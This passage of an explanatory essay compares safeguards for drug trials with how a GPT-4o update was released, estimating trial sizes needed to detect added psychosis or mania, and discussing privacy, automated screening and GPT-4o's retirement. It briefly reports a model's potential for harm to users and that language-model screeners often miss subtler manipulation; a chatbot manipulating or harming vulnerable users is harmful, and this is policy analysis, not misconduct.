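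Weisenthal's example is statins, which lower cholesterol. If the people who rate the chatbot's answers prefer diet and exercise, it will tend to recommend them, but the raters' preference doesn't change anyone's chance of a heart attack. Ratings from doctors should be better, but they are still opinions, like those of the specialists who graded RL-DITR's doses.

Such a chatbot can still give good advice, because its training text includes guidelines based on trials. It can also search the medical literature or help patients decide which side effects they would accept. But it relies on evidence that other people produced, and it cannot detect from its own conversations that a drug it recommends is doing harm.

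Engineers could train a model on doctors' notes instead, but it would copy the doctors' policy, including decisions to withdraw care. To improve on the doctors, it would need data on what happened to the patients afterwards. Pei and colleagues used such data to learn a policy for sepsis doses, but too few patients had been treated as the policy recommended to judge it. Randomising treatment would give firmer evidence. Weisenthal concludes that the main barrier to randomising is ethical, since engineers can't experiment on patients as freely as they can with a chatbot's answers.

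### Medicine's safeguards

Medicine has rules for trying new treatments on people, and the GPT-4o update met few of them.

| Safeguard | In a drug trial | In the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Small groups first, with a safety check before each larger one | A small test of approval and use, then everyone within two days |
| Stopping rule | Agreed in advance | None published |
| Independent monitoring | An outside committee | OpenAI's own staff |
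| Consent | Participants hear the foreseeable risks | No advance announcement |
| Long follow-up | Months or years | A short test before launch |

Most of these would be practical for a chatbot. A company could give a new version to a random 1% of users and keep a similar group on the old one for several months. Suppose the new version doubled the share of people showing signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.14%. With 10,000 people in each group, the company would expect 14 cases against 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With about 34,000 in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and ChatGPT has many thousands of times that number of users. An outside board could see the results and order the company to stop the trial if the rate passed a limit set beforehand.

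But somebody would have to search private conversations for signs of illness, and many users would object. Automatic screening that reports only totals would intrude less, but it would make mistakes. Williams and colleagues found that language models often miss subtler manipulation.

Chatbots also differ from drugs in some ways that matter for trials. A drug is the same substance for everyone who takes it, while a chatbot gives a different answer in every conversation, so a trial of one version can't check most of what it will tell people. Doctors prescribe a drug for a known condition, but anyone can open a chatbot, including people whom a trial would exclude as too ill. Chatbots also change quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so the results of a twelve-month follow-up would often apply to a model that nobody uses any more. Requiring a long trial for every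 update would delay updates that fix problems as well as those that introduce them.

A chatbot is technically easy to withdraw, which is a reason to allow shorter trials than for a drug. But some people become attached to a particular version. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that it brought the model back for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because it had struggled to contain the model's potential for harm, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision.
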